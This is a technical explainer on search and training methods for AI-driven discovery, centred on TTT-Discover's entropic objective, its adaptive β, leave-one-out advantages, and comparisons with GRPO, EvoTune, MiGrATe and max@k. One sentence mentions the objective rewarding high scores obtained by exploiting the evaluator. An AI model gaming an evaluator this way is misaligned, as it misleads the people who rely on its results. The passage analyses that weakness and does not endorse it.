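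No procedure was reliably better than the greedy baseline across the 12 combinations of model and problem. PUCT and a closely related rule helped on some of them, especially on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Expanding several parents per turn, as TTT-Discover does, didn't consistently add to the gain and sometimes reversed it. The highest-ranked procedure simply expanded the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one the other 20%. In resampled comparisons, it beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations 91% of the time, compared with 3% for the full OpenEvolve procedure. But with 30 procedures tested, one could easily do this well by luck, and the advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for this (p = 0.68). A similar rule, with 10% random choices,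 also came within about 10% of PUCT's runtime in TTT-Discover's kernel test.

These results conflict with ThetaEvolve's less than they might seem to. Each run by Gupta and colleagues had between 160 and 1,600 attempts, whereas a large database helped Wang and colleagues only after about 20,000, and a TTT-Discover run has 25,600. Greedy methods have an advantage in short runs because a varied archive needs time to become useful. The comparison also left out training, so it can't show whether the model learns better when it builds on a varied set of parents.

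Gupta and colleagues recommend choosing the procedure during the search. By the halfway point, the ranking of runs was usually close to the final one. They simulated a scheme that starts 12 runs with different procedures and cuts them to five at 25% of a full run, two at 50% and one at 75%. This takes as much computation as five complete runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the best of five greedy runs and 82.49% for committing to one randomly chosen procedure. In a training search, each run would need its own copy of the trained weights, and LoRA adapters are convenient for this. Stopping a run would discard what its model had learned.

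The model can also learn which earlier attempt to build on. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), the model outputs both a parent and an idea to try on it, and training during the search rewards the pair according to the resulting score. A pair earns a positive reward if its result is in the top 30%, which provides more feedback than rewarding only the best result. The experiments are on machine-learning tasks, such as building a model that predicts well on a given dataset.

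### Choosing the first parents

A search needs at least one starting candidate, or seed, which can be random, trivial or as good as the existing record. TTT-Discover used all three kinds. On the mathematical problems, it started from random step functions. For one kernel competition, the seed was a matrix-multiplication example from the programming language's documentation, included mainly to show the syntax. For the biology problem, the seed was the code of MAGIC, the noise-removal method with the best previous result on the benchmark. In one AtCoder contest, TTT-Discover started from a program by another AI system, ALE-Agent, that would have finished fifth, and improved it enough to finish first. In the other contest, it reached first place from scratch.

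Starting from a record saves the effort of rediscovering it, but can confine the search to similar solutions. Both effects appeared in work on the first autocorrelation inequality, where a smaller bound is better. Wang and colleagues gave ThetaEvolve an additional seed, AlphaEvolve's solution, which has a bound of 1.503164. Without training, the search lowered the bound to 1.503133, a new record at the time but an improvement of only 0.00003. Most of the generated programs made small changes to the existing step function, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the solution may already have been a local minimum. TTT-Discover started from random functions and found a quite different function, with 30,000 pieces, that gives a bound of 1.50287, improving on AlphaEvolve's result by more than nine times as much as ThetaEvolve had.

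However, TTT-Discover used a model with 120 billion parameters, and ThetaEvolve used one with 8 billion. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover from random functions with a different 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 1.50525, which is worse than the record that ThetaEvolve had been given. A random start leaves room for a new kind of solution, but the model must be strong enough to match the record first.

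If no good solution exists yet, a search can use part of its budget to generate its own seeds. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) studied this with frozen models on five tasks, including circle packing, a 100-city travelling-salesman problem and job scheduling. The median score of a run's first 15 candidates helped predict its final result, and runs that started badly often stayed near their poor early candidates. Filtering out similar candidates made the runs more varied but did not consistently improve their scores.

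Sakarvadia and colleagues begin with many independent attempts to improve the same initial program. When the best score stops rising, they take the 15 best candidates, leaving out near-duplicates, and start the ordinary search from these. For circle packing, they switch when the best score has gained less than 0.1 over 10% of the budget. With the same total number of tokens, this two-stage method beat both making only independent attempts and starting the ordinary search immediately. In three published search systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, starting from the single best candidate of the first stage raised final scores by 2% to 21%. They chose the stopping thresholds partly from the first stage's progress curves, so the right moment to switch may be harder to find on a new problem.

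It is unclear how much a training run would gain from this. The budgets were between 150,000 and 2 million tokens, while a TTT-Discover run generates about 400 million, so it has far more time to recover from a bad start. Its first turn also works like a small version of the same method, making 512 attempts from the seeds before reusing any candidate, though this is only 2% of the run.

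## The entropic objective and how its strength is set

The advantage each attempt receives depends on what the training maximises, and the average reward is a poor choice when only the best result counts. Suppose one policy always scores 0.80, while another scores 0.50 with probability 95% and 1.00 with probability 5%. The first policy has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.525. But over 50 attempts, the second policy has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of scoring 1.00 at least once, while the first policy's best score is still 0.80.

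### The objective

TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with the entropic objective, which counts high rewards more than low ones. For the attempts a that a policy makes from one parent, it is

J = log E[exp(β · R(a))]

Here R(a) is the reward, E is the average over the policy's attempts, and β is a positive number that sets how much more high rewards count than low ones. With β = 10, an attempt that scores 1.00 contributes e⁵ (about 148) times as much to the average as one that scores 0.50.

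The two policies are equally good by this measure when

exp(0.8β) = 0.95 · exp(0.5β) + 0.05 · exp(β)

which happens at β ≈ 14.9. Below that value the objective favours the steady policy, and above it the risky one. Dividing J by β puts the result on the same scale as the rewards:

V = (1/β) · log E[exp(β · R(a))]

For any given β, this changes neither the ranking of the policies nor the direction of the gradient. The steady policy has V = 0.80 at every β, while the risky policy's V rises with β:

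| β | near 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14.9 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V of the risky policy | 0.525 | 0.532 | 0.589 | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

### From the average to the maximum

When β is small, exp(βR) is close to 1 + βR + β²R²/2. Averaging this, taking the logarithm with log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, and dividing by β gives

V ≈ mean + (β/2) · variance

As β approaches 0, the entropic objective reduces to the mean reward, so ordinary training is a limiting case. For small positive β, the objective is approximately the mean plus a bonus for variance. The risky policy's variance is about 0.0119, so at β = 1 this approximation gives 0.531, close to the exact 0.532.

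If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula is exact for every β. For the risky policy, it soon becomes inaccurate as β grows. Using only the mean and variance would put the switch between the two policies at β ≈ 46 instead of 14.9. The next term in the expansion depends on skewness, and the risky policy's rewards are strongly skewed, with many ordinary results and a few very good ones. The entropic objective scores such a policy higher than one whose rewards vary equally in both directions.

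Suppose the policy reaches its highest possible reward, R_max, with probability p. The average of exp(βR) is at least p · exp(β · R_max) and at most exp(β · R_max), so V lies between R_max + ln(p)/β and R_max. As β grows, ln(p)/β shrinks to zero and V approaches R_max. For the risky policy, the lower bound is 1 − 3.0/β, which matches the last three values in the table to three decimal places.

However, the maximum is not quite the right goal for a search with a limited budget. Suppose the risky policy scored 1.00 only once in a million attempts and 0.50 otherwise. The switch would then come at β ≈ 69, because ln(p) changes only from −3.0 to −13.8. With β = 70, the objective would rank this policy above a guaranteed 0.80, even though a run of 25,600 attempts would have only a 2.5% chance of producing a 1.00. A very large β therefore rewards a policy for successes that the run will probably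 never produce.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula for V is older than its use in machine learning. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) studied processes that move from state to state, partly by chance and partly through a decision-maker's choices. The goal was to maximise the "certain equivalent" reward, the guaranteed amount that the decision-maker values as much as an uncertain one. If the decision-maker values an amount x at exp(βx), known as exponential utility, the certain equivalent of an uncertain reward R is the x that solves exp(βx) = E[exp(βR)], and this x is V. A decision-maker with β = 14.9 would be equally happy with a guaranteed 0.80 and with one draw from the risky policy.

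Howard and Matheson assumed constant risk sensitivity, which exponential utility has. Adding the same amount to every outcome adds that amount to V, so a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much they already have. In finance and engineering, β is often negative, which penalises variance and, in the limit, makes V equal to the gamble's worst outcome. A positive β makes sense for discovery because a bad attempt wastes only the computation that produced it.

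Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to language models in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They trained on large sets of mathematics questions, aiming to solve more questions when the model has several attempts at each. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this as concurrent work on the same objective. TTT-Discover uses J, which omits the factor 1/β, whereas Jiang and colleagues use V.

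### The gradient and its weights

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its contents divided by the contents. Together with the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, which also gives the gradient of the average reward, this leads to

∇J = ∇E[exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)] = E[w(a) · ∇log π(a)]

w(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / E[exp(βR)]

Training works as it does for the average reward, except that the weight w(a) replaces the reward. The weights average exactly 1, so 1 is the natural baseline and the advantage is w(a) − 1. For the risky policy at β = 14.9, an attempt that scores 1.00 has a weight of about 19.8, and one that scores 0.50 has a weight of 0.01. The successes are 5% of the attempts but account for 99% of the total weight.

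We can also read the update as imitation. Multiplying each attempt's probability by its weight gives a new distribution, q(a) = π(a) · w(a), and ∇J is the gradient for training the model to reproduce attempts drawn from q. Each update moves the model a small step towards q, where good attempts are more common.

### Why training on the average can work against the best attempt

Ordinary training can make the best attempt less likely. Suppose that a model writes a worthless program that scores 0 in 20% of attempts, one that scores 0.6 in 79%, and one that scores 1.0 in 1%. The average score is 0.484, so both working programs have positive advantages, +0.116 and +0.516. But the model writes the common program 79 times as often as the best one, so training pushes the common program up more in total. Because probabilities must sum to one, a small training step on the average reward in a simple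 policy with one adjustable number per program raises the common program's probability and lowers the best program's.

With β = 10, the weights are 0.002, 0.75 and 41. The common program's advantage is now negative, because 0.75 is less than 1, and the same kind of step raises the best program's probability. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for this kind of policy, if some action has a reward between the worst and the best, a step on the average reward lowers the best action's probability from some starting policy. They also prove that a step on the entropic objective always raises that probability if β is large enough. A sufficient value is ln(1/p)/Δ, where p is the best action's current probability and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Here that is ln(100)/0.4, or about 11.5.

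Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 possible actions. The best has a reward of 1.0, and the policy starts concentrated around another peak with a reward of 0.6. Training stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more. The largest values of β took longer to get there, and Jiang and colleagues prove that raising β beyond some point makes each step's improvement smaller. This slowdown is due to their factor of 1/β. A weight can never exceed 1/p, so dividing by a larger and larger β eventually shrinks the advantage. TTT-Discover omits the factor and avoids this particular problem.

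The proofs assume an exact average over all possible actions. A real run has only the attempts the model produced, and no value of β can increase the weight of a program that isn't among them. The entropic objective therefore helps the model learn from a rare success only after the search has found one.

### Why a fixed β fails

Jiang and colleagues tested β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on two language models for mathematics, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. As β increased, the models solved a larger share of the training questions at least once, but their average reward rose more slowly. This may be because a larger β shifts training toward harder questions. When rewards are 0 or 1, training puts the most weight on questions with a success rate of 1/(1 + exp(β/2)), which is 50% for β near 0, 27% for β = 2, and 2% for β = 8. They recommend β = 2, which gave good results both for single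 attempts and for the best of 32 attempts.

That recommendation doesn't carry over to problems where rewards have no standard scale. In the AtCoder contests, scores can be in the hundreds of thousands, so with β = 2 a lead of ten points would multiply an attempt's weight by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. If a kernel's reward is the inverse of its runtime in microseconds, cutting the runtime from 1,371 to 1,161 microseconds raises the reward by only 0.00013, which with β = 2 increases the weight by less than 0.03%.

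Even on one problem, the spread of rewards changes during a run. On the Erdős problem, rewards start at about 2.0, but the rewards for the best human bound and the record differ by only about 0.00035. With β = 2, the record would have 0.07% more weight than the human bound. Giving it twice the weight of the human bound would take a β of about 2,000. But early in the run, when a single group might include rewards of 2.0 and 2.6, a β of 2,000 would give almost all the weight to one attempt. The update would then depend on that attempt, including its irrelevant details.

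Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that a large β made training unstable early on, and that with a small β the advantages almost vanished later, when improvements became harder to find. In their kernel experiment, progress with a constant β slowed late in training.

Jiang and colleagues also tried changing β during training. They lowered it gradually from a high value, switched from the entropic objective to the average reward, and used larger values for harder questions. None of these schedules gave better single-attempt accuracy than a constant β = 2. But their rewards were always 0 or 1, so the scale of the rewards stayed the same, and single-attempt accuracy is an average. In a discovery run, the differences between rewards shrink and the goal is the maximum reward, so their result is weak evidence against adjusting β there.

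### Choosing β for each group

TTT-Discover chooses a separate β for each group of attempts. For a group of N attempts with rewards r₁ … r_N, the algorithm calculates each attempt's share of the total exponential weight:

qᵢ = exp(β · rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · rⱼ)

With β = 0, every share is 1/N. As β increases, the weight moves to the best attempts. The KL divergence from equal shares measures how far it has moved, and the rule chooses the β for which

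Σᵢ qᵢ · ln(N · qᵢ) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The left side is 0 at β = 0 and never falls as β rises, because its slope is β times the variance of the rewards under the shares q. The algorithm can therefore find β by bisection, repeatedly halving a range that contains the answer and keeping the half in which the target lies. Feng and colleagues' version uses 60 steps, which take almost no time compared with generating the attempts.

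The divergence would be exactly ln 2 if half of the attempts shared the weight equally and the rest had none. The rule is therefore about as selective as discarding half of the group, but its weights rise gradually with reward. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the solution is β ≈ 1.18/σ in a large group, so β rises as the rewards become more alike. With this β, only attempts more than 0.59 standard deviations above the mean have a positive advantage. These are about 28% of the attempts, compared with half under an ordinary mean baseline.

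The rule also limits the influence of a single lucky result. If one attempt in a group of 64 succeeds and the other 63 fail equally, the successful one receives about 31% of the weight. No attempt in a group of 64 can receive more, because for any given weight on one attempt, the divergence is smallest when the others split the rest equally. A fixed, very large β would give the successful attempt nearly 100%.

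An equivalent way to write V shows what the rule changes:

V = max over q of { E_q[R] − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ π) }

V is the maximum, over distributions q, of the average reward under q minus a penalty for q's divergence from the model's current distribution π. The q that achieves this maximum is the reweighted distribution that appears in the gradient. *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, a set of lecture notes, uses this form for a problem with costs in place of rewards. When β is fixed, the penalty per unit of divergence is 1/β, and how far q moves from π depends on the differences in reward. TTT-Discover instead fixes the divergence and adjusts β, much as the older relative entropy policy search does.

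This divergence is separate from the KL penalty in TTT-Discover's advantages, which compares the trained model with the original and builds up over the whole run. The ln 2 target applies to each group of attempts separately and sets the divergence between two ways of weighting that group. The model doesn't necessarily move by ln 2, because the change also depends on the size of the training step.

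*Alpha-RTL* (2026), which applies test-time training to hardware designs, treats the target as an adjustable budget. A smaller target keeps the weights more equal, and a larger one can give a single attempt most of the weight. The paper uses ln 2 on its standard benchmark and a varying target in one case study. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used ln 2 in all their experiments, so their results don't show whether another value would work better.

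### The leave-one-out advantage

The exact weight w(a) requires an average over all the attempts that the model could make. TTT-Discover estimates that average from the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = exp(β · rᵢ) / [ (1/(N − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} exp(β · rⱼ) ] − 1

The formula divides each attempt's exponential reward by the average for the other N − 1 attempts, so an outstanding attempt doesn't raise the average it is compared with. The code first subtracts the group's highest reward from every reward. The subtraction cancels out in the ratio, but it prevents a β in the thousands from producing numbers too large for the computer to store. The code also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

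Take a group of four attempts with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Bisection gives β ≈ 1.45.

| Reward | Share of weight | Entropic advantage | Advantage with a mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.97 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 4% | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.34 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 77% | +8.9 | +1.5 |

A mean baseline makes the second-best attempt more likely, because its reward of 2 is above the average of 1.5, but the entropic advantage makes it less likely, because its 18% share of the weight is below the equal share of 25%. The three worst attempts also have more similar advantages than with the mean baseline, so the update mostly separates the best attempt from the rest.

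The leave-one-out formula increases the contrast between attempts. If the average included all four attempts, the best one would have an advantage of +2.07 instead of +8.9, although all the signs would be the same. The difference is proportionally smaller in larger groups. For one success among 64 attempts, the formula gives the success an advantage of about +28, compared with +19 if the average included it.

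The advantages also depend on the target. With a target of 0.1 instead of ln 2, β would be about 0.41 and the four advantages would be −0.59, −0.33, +0.15 and +1.2, so the second-best attempt's advantage would stay positive.

### Shifting and rescaling the rewards

Adding a constant b to every reward multiplies every exponential by exp(βb), which cancels in the ratio. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c makes the rule choose β/c, so the products β · rᵢ stay the same. Neither change affects the advantages, so rewards of 2.6250, 2.6251, 2.6252 and 2.6253, for which β is about 14,500, give the same four advantages as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With Jiang and colleagues' factor of 1/β included, the advantages would grow in proportion to c.

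As a result, TTT-Discover can use the same settings for inverse runtimes, contest scores and mathematical bounds. A linear shaping function makes no difference unless it clips the scores or changes the gap between valid and failed attempts. A nonlinear function can still matter because it changes the relative sizes of the differences between scores. Feng and colleagues keep ThetaEvolve's cubic reward for the third autocorrelation inequality, even though they use the entropic objective with an adaptive β.

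However, the rule amplifies meaningless differences as much as real ones. If all 64 kernels in a group are equally fast and their measured times differ only by chance, β rises until the kernel with the luckiest measurement gets a large positive advantage. With a mean baseline, the advantages would be only as large as the measurement errors. The rule also gives a high score obtained by exploiting the evaluator the same weight as a genuine one.

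Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, treat a high β as a sign that the model is settling on one kind of solution, because β rises as the rewards in a group become more equal. They respond by increasing a bonus for exploration. Because the size of β depends on the units of the reward, they first divide it by a reference value. Similar rewards do not always mean similar solutions, however, since very different programs can earn nearly the same score.

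### When many attempts fail

The number of failed attempts in a group, which all earn zero, affects how strongly the rule separates the successful ones. Suppose 8 of 64 attempts at the Erdős problem crash and the other 56 earn about 2.625. Moving all the weight away from the crashes gives a divergence of only ln(64/56), or 0.13. To reach 0.69, β must rise until the rule also favors the better valid attempts over the worse ones, whereas a mean baseline would barely separate them.

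If 40 of 64 attempts crash, giving the 24 valid ones more weight is enough to reach the target. The rule then sets β ≈ 1.2, which gives each crash an advantage of about −0.9 and each valid attempt about +1.5. At that β, an attempt that sets a new record gets only about 0.04% more weight than one that matches the best human bound. When more than half of a group fails, the update therefore mainly teaches the model to produce valid candidates, and strongly favors the best of them only if their rewards are far apart. This may help early in a run, but on a problem where most attempts keep failing, the model would learn little from small improvements.

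### When several attempts tie for best

In the opposite case, too many attempts share the highest reward. If m of the N attempts tie for best, then as β grows, each of them approaches a share of 1/m and the others approach zero. The divergence approaches ln(N/m) and never exceeds it. Reaching ln 2 at a finite β requires N/m to be greater than 2, so the target cannot be met when half or more of the group tie for best. In a group of 64, the rule has a finite solution with 31 tied attempts but not with 32.

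Such ties are normal when an evaluator can only pass or fail a candidate, because any group with a success rate of at least 50% has them. They can also occur with continuous scores if many attempts arrive at the same solution. In these cases, a program that simply keeps raising β until it reaches the target would never stop. Feng and colleagues point out that the search for β needs a documented upper limit or another fallback. The code for *Evolving in Thought Space* uses the upper limit of its search range when it can't reach the target.

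With a high enough limit, the advantages are close to −1 for every attempt below the top and (N − m)/(m − 1) for each of the m attempts tied for the top reward. If 32 of 64 attempts tie, each of them gets about +1.03. If 60 tie, each gets only about +0.07, and the update mainly discourages the other four. If all 64 tie, the group provides no learning signal. *Alpha-RTL* also sets every advantage to zero when the highest and lowest rewards differ by less than 10⁻¹².

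When 64 results differ only by tiny rounding errors, a solution for β usually exists, but it is enormous. The update then favours whichever attempt the rounding errors helped. A threshold like the one in *Alpha-RTL* prevents this only if it is larger than the differences.

### Bias from a finite group

Feng and colleagues note that the leave-one-out formula gives a biased estimate of the exact advantage. The formula divides by an average over a limited number of attempts. Underestimating that average raises the ratio by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the estimated weight is too large on average.

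The risky policy shows how large the error can be when β is fixed. At β = 14.9, the exact advantage of an attempt that scores 1.00 is about 18.8. About one in eight groups of 64 attempts contains exactly one success, and the other 63 attempts in such a group all score 0.50. The formula compares the success only with these 63, which gives it an advantage of about 1,719. The adaptive rule would lower β to 6.7 for this group, reducing the advantage to about 28.

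With a fixed β, the leave-one-out estimate has the right direction on average for each parent. Its denominator doesn't depend on the attempt being weighted, so the error changes only the average length of the step. The adaptive rule doesn't have this guarantee, because it calculates β from all the rewards in the group, including that attempt's own. It also uses a different β for each parent and each turn, so the run as a whole doesn't optimize any single J. However, the adaptive rule limits every advantage in a group of 64 to about 28 before the KL penalty, whatever the units of the reward.

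## Other objectives that favour high-reward attempts

When four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, TTT-Discover's rule gives the best attempt 77% of the total weight and the second-best 18%. The update makes every attempt except the best less likely. Other training methods treat the same rewards differently. Some come from robotics and symbolic regression, some come from earlier systems that train on a single problem, and some aim to maximise the best of k results directly.

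### Imitating attempts in proportion to reward

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted robots to learn from movements they had already made, without a long series of random experiments. Their method converts each reward into a positive weight u(r) and fits the policy to past attempts by maximising

Σ u(rᵢ) · log π(aᵢ)

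This is imitation in which good attempts count for more. If u(r) is the reward itself, the four attempts get 0%, 17%, 33% and 50% of the weight. But adding 100 to every reward would bring all four shares to about 25%, and the policy would imitate good and bad attempts almost equally. An exponential weight, u(r) = exp(βr), avoids this problem because a constant added to every reward cancels out of the shares. With β = 1.45, the shares are the same as TTT-Discover's.

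The two methods still differ in how far they move the policy on one batch. A single small step of either method moves the policy in the same direction on average, because the −1 in the entropic advantage only reduces noise. But reward-weighted regression fits the policy to the weighted attempts before collecting new ones. A very flexible policy fitted this way would produce the best of the four attempts 77% of the time and nothing outside the four.

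*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) limits how far such a fit can go. It looks for the distribution with the highest average reward whose KL divergence from the observed attempts is at most a budget ε. In the simplest case, with one starting situation, the solution again has exponential weights, exp(r/η), and the budget determines η as the value that minimises

g(η) = η · ε + η · ln[ (1/N) · Σ exp(rᵢ/η) ]

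The slope of g is the budget ε minus the divergence, so the two are equal at the minimum. With ε = ln 2 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, η is about 0.69, which is the reciprocal of TTT-Discover's β of 1.45. Yuksekgonul and colleagues credit relative entropy policy search for this idea. In that older method, however, the budget limits the distribution that the new policy is fitted to, whereas in TTT-Discover it only sets the weights for one gradient step. The older method's budget is also an upper limit, so part of it can go unused when most attempts in a group tie for best.

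### Training on the top fraction

Petersen, Landajuela and colleagues (2021) faced a problem much like discovery in *Deep Symbolic Regression*. Given one dataset, they trained a small network to write formulas and wanted the single formula that fitted the data best. Their risk-seeking policy gradient maximises the average reward of the top fraction ε of attempts. If R_ε is the reward that separates this fraction from the rest, the advantage is

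Aᵢ = (rᵢ − R_ε) / ε if rᵢ ≥ R_ε, and 0 otherwise

With rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and ε = ½, the cutoff is the median, 1.5, and the advantages are 0, 0, +1 and +3. With ε = ¼, the cutoff rises to 2.25 and only the best attempt has a nonzero advantage, which is again +3. Petersen and colleagues used the top 5%, which would be about three attempts in a group of 64. Their method recovered the exact formula more often than the same network trained on the average reward.

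A crash gets an advantage of zero here, so the update makes crashes rarer only by making successful attempts more likely. The advantages also scale with the rewards. If every reward were multiplied by the same constant, the Adam optimiser, which TTT-Discover uses, would cancel most of the effect, because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. But Adam can't correct an imbalance within a batch, so a parent whose attempts vary widely in reward would still dominate the update over one whose attempts differ only slightly.

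### ThetaEvolve's clipped updates

ThetaEvolve uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training language models. In its original form, GRPO divides the mean-baseline advantages of −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5 by the group's standard deviation, here 1.12, which gives −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The second-best attempt still becomes more likely, and the best attempt's advantage is only three times as large.

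Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards, but failed attempts can still distort the advantages. Suppose 15 attempts at the second autocorrelation inequality score between 0.940 and 0.945 and one crashes, earning −0.2. The crash accounts for almost all of the standard deviation of 0.28. Its advantage is −3.9, while the advantages of the best and worst valid attempts differ by only 0.02. Phan and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues omit the division because it gives too much weight to groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

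GRPO also limits how much the model can change in response to one batch. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the attempt was sampled, and maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − 0.2, 1 + 0.28) · A )

Clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has risen by 28%, and to lower the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. Wang and colleagues take this asymmetry from earlier work on language models. The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.0128, while one with probability 0.9 reaches certainty before the limit applies. A higher upper limit therefore lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. Clipping has an effect only once the model differs from the version that produced the attempts.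 TTT-Discover makes only one update per batch, so clipping would make little difference to it.

None of this favours the best attempt beyond its reward, but it still improved the search. Wang and colleagues compared runs that trained the model with runs that kept it frozen, on seven combinations of model and problem, with three runs each. The best trained run beat the best frozen one in all seven, although the frozen searches had between 1.5 and 3 times as many turns. Training also improved the average in six. The exception was the matrix-determinant problem with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the trained runs averaged 0.481 after 100 turns and the frozen ones 0.492 after 300.

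### EvoTune's better-and-worse pairs

EvoTune uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. For each prompt, the model writes eight outputs. The training program divides those with valid programs into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, then randomly pairs outputs from one half with outputs from the other. It also pairs failed outputs with valid ones. For example, valid outputs with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 are paired so that either 3 is preferred to 1 and 2 to 0, or 3 is preferred to 0 and 2 to 1. The second-best output is preferred in its pair just as the best is, and these preferences would be the same if the best had scored 300.

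The training then uses a form of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model until it favours the better output of each pair. Let u be an output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original one. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( κ · [1/u(worse) − 1/u(better)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and κ = 0.4. The more common version of the loss has log u(better) − log u(worse) inside the square brackets. In that version, making the better output more likely always lowers the loss further. In EvoTune's version, once the better output's probability has doubled, 1/u(better) is 0.5, and all further increases together can add only 0.5 to the bracket. The model therefore has little incentive to concentrate on one winner. Surina and colleagues compared the two versions on bin packing with one model.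 Both beat the frozen search, and EvoTune's version found better programs and more distinct scores.

A filter somewhat favours high scores by dropping every pair whose better program scores below the 30th percentile of recent outputs, a threshold that rises as the search improves. After every 3,200 outputs, the model is trained on pairs from all stages of the search.

After 22,400 outputs, the best program found was better on average with training than without it in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, with ten runs each. On bin packing, for example, training reduced the gap to a reference value from 3.03% to 2.80% with one model and from 3.61% to 3.23% with another. Some of the other differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

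Surina and colleagues also tested ReST-EM, a simple relative of reward-weighted regression that trains the model to imitate only outputs above a threshold. The threshold starts at the 60th percentile and rises in each of three rounds. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the model would imitate the best two attempts in the first round and only the best in the other rounds. On bin packing with one model, ReST-EM beat the frozen search but did worse than training on pairs at all three learning rates tested. It was also harder to tune. Its worse performance suggests that bad attempts contain useful information, although Surina and colleagues explored few settings other than the learning rate.

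### MiGrATe's mixed groups

MiGrATe keeps GRPO's mean baseline and clipping but adds the best past attempts, and variations on them, to each group. Adding a past success raises the group's average, which lowers the advantages of the other attempts. Suppose four new attempts score 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the best past attempt scored 5. The average is 2.2, and the advantages are −2.2, −1.2, −0.2, +0.8 and +2.8. The new attempt that scored 2 would have had an advantage of +0.5 without the past attempt, but training now makes it less likely. MiGrATe can therefore produce part of the effect of an entropic objective without changing the formula for the advantage.

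The update also isn't an exact gradient step, because it treats every attempt in the group as a response to the ordinary prompt, even if an earlier version of the model or a different prompt produced it. The ratio in the loss compares the model before and after the current update, so it doesn't correct for this. For attempts from these other sources, training is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning on the model's own output.

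| Method | Hidden words found | Molecule score | Grid puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, variations on past bests | 45.3% | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| Frozen model, list of past bests in the prompt | 40.7% | 0.74 | 59.3% |
| GRPO, new attempts only | 10.0% | 0.73 | 55.6% |
| GRPO with past bests | 12.7% | 0.77 | 56.2% |
| MiGrATe | 71.3% | 0.79 | 62.4% |

The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of 1,024 programs solved it, on a set of 54 small puzzles. On the word problem, ordinary GRPO did far worse than a frozen model that could see its earlier successes, so changing the weights did not make up for the lack of earlier attempts. Combining the two worked much better than either alone. The best mixture depended on the task. For the word problem it contained four variations, one past attempt and nothing from the ordinary prompt, while for the puzzles 11 of the 16 attempts came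 from that prompt. Each output on the word problem contained two guesses and earned the higher of their scores, so the reward already favoured the best result.

### Maximising the best of k

Max@k is the expected best reward from k attempts, E[max(r₁, …, r_k)]. If every reward is 0 or 1, it equals pass@k, the probability of at least one success. Max@k describes the goal of a search more directly than an exponential objective does, and it leads to a simple training weight.

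The gradient of max@k pushes up each of the k attempts in proportion to the highest reward in the set. As with other policy gradients, we can subtract any baseline that doesn't depend on the attempt being weighted, and the highest reward among the other k − 1 is a natural choice. This leaves

max(whole set) − max(set without attempt i)

In a set of attempts, the best attempt's weight is the difference between its reward and the runner-up's, and every other attempt's weight is zero. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the whole group of attempts as the set in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*. In *Pass@k Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) let k be smaller than the group and average each attempt's weight over all sets of k attempts that contain it.

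For k = 2 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, each attempt belongs to three pairs. The best attempt's reward is higher by 3, 2 and 1 in its pairs, so its weight is the average, 2. The attempt with reward 2 is higher by 2 and 1 in two pairs and gets 0 for the third, so its weight is 1. The attempt with reward 1 is higher only than the one with reward 0, so its weight is 1/3, and the worst attempt's weight is 0. Dividing each weight by the total gives shares that we can compare with those of exponential weighting.

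| Weighting | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max@2 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Max@3 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Max@4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Exponential, adaptive β | 1% | 4% | 18% | 77% |

In this group, TTT-Discover's rule is close to max@3. The max@k weights are never negative, so a practical version should also subtract their average. The second-best attempt then has an advantage of +0.17 for k = 2 and −0.08 for k = 3.

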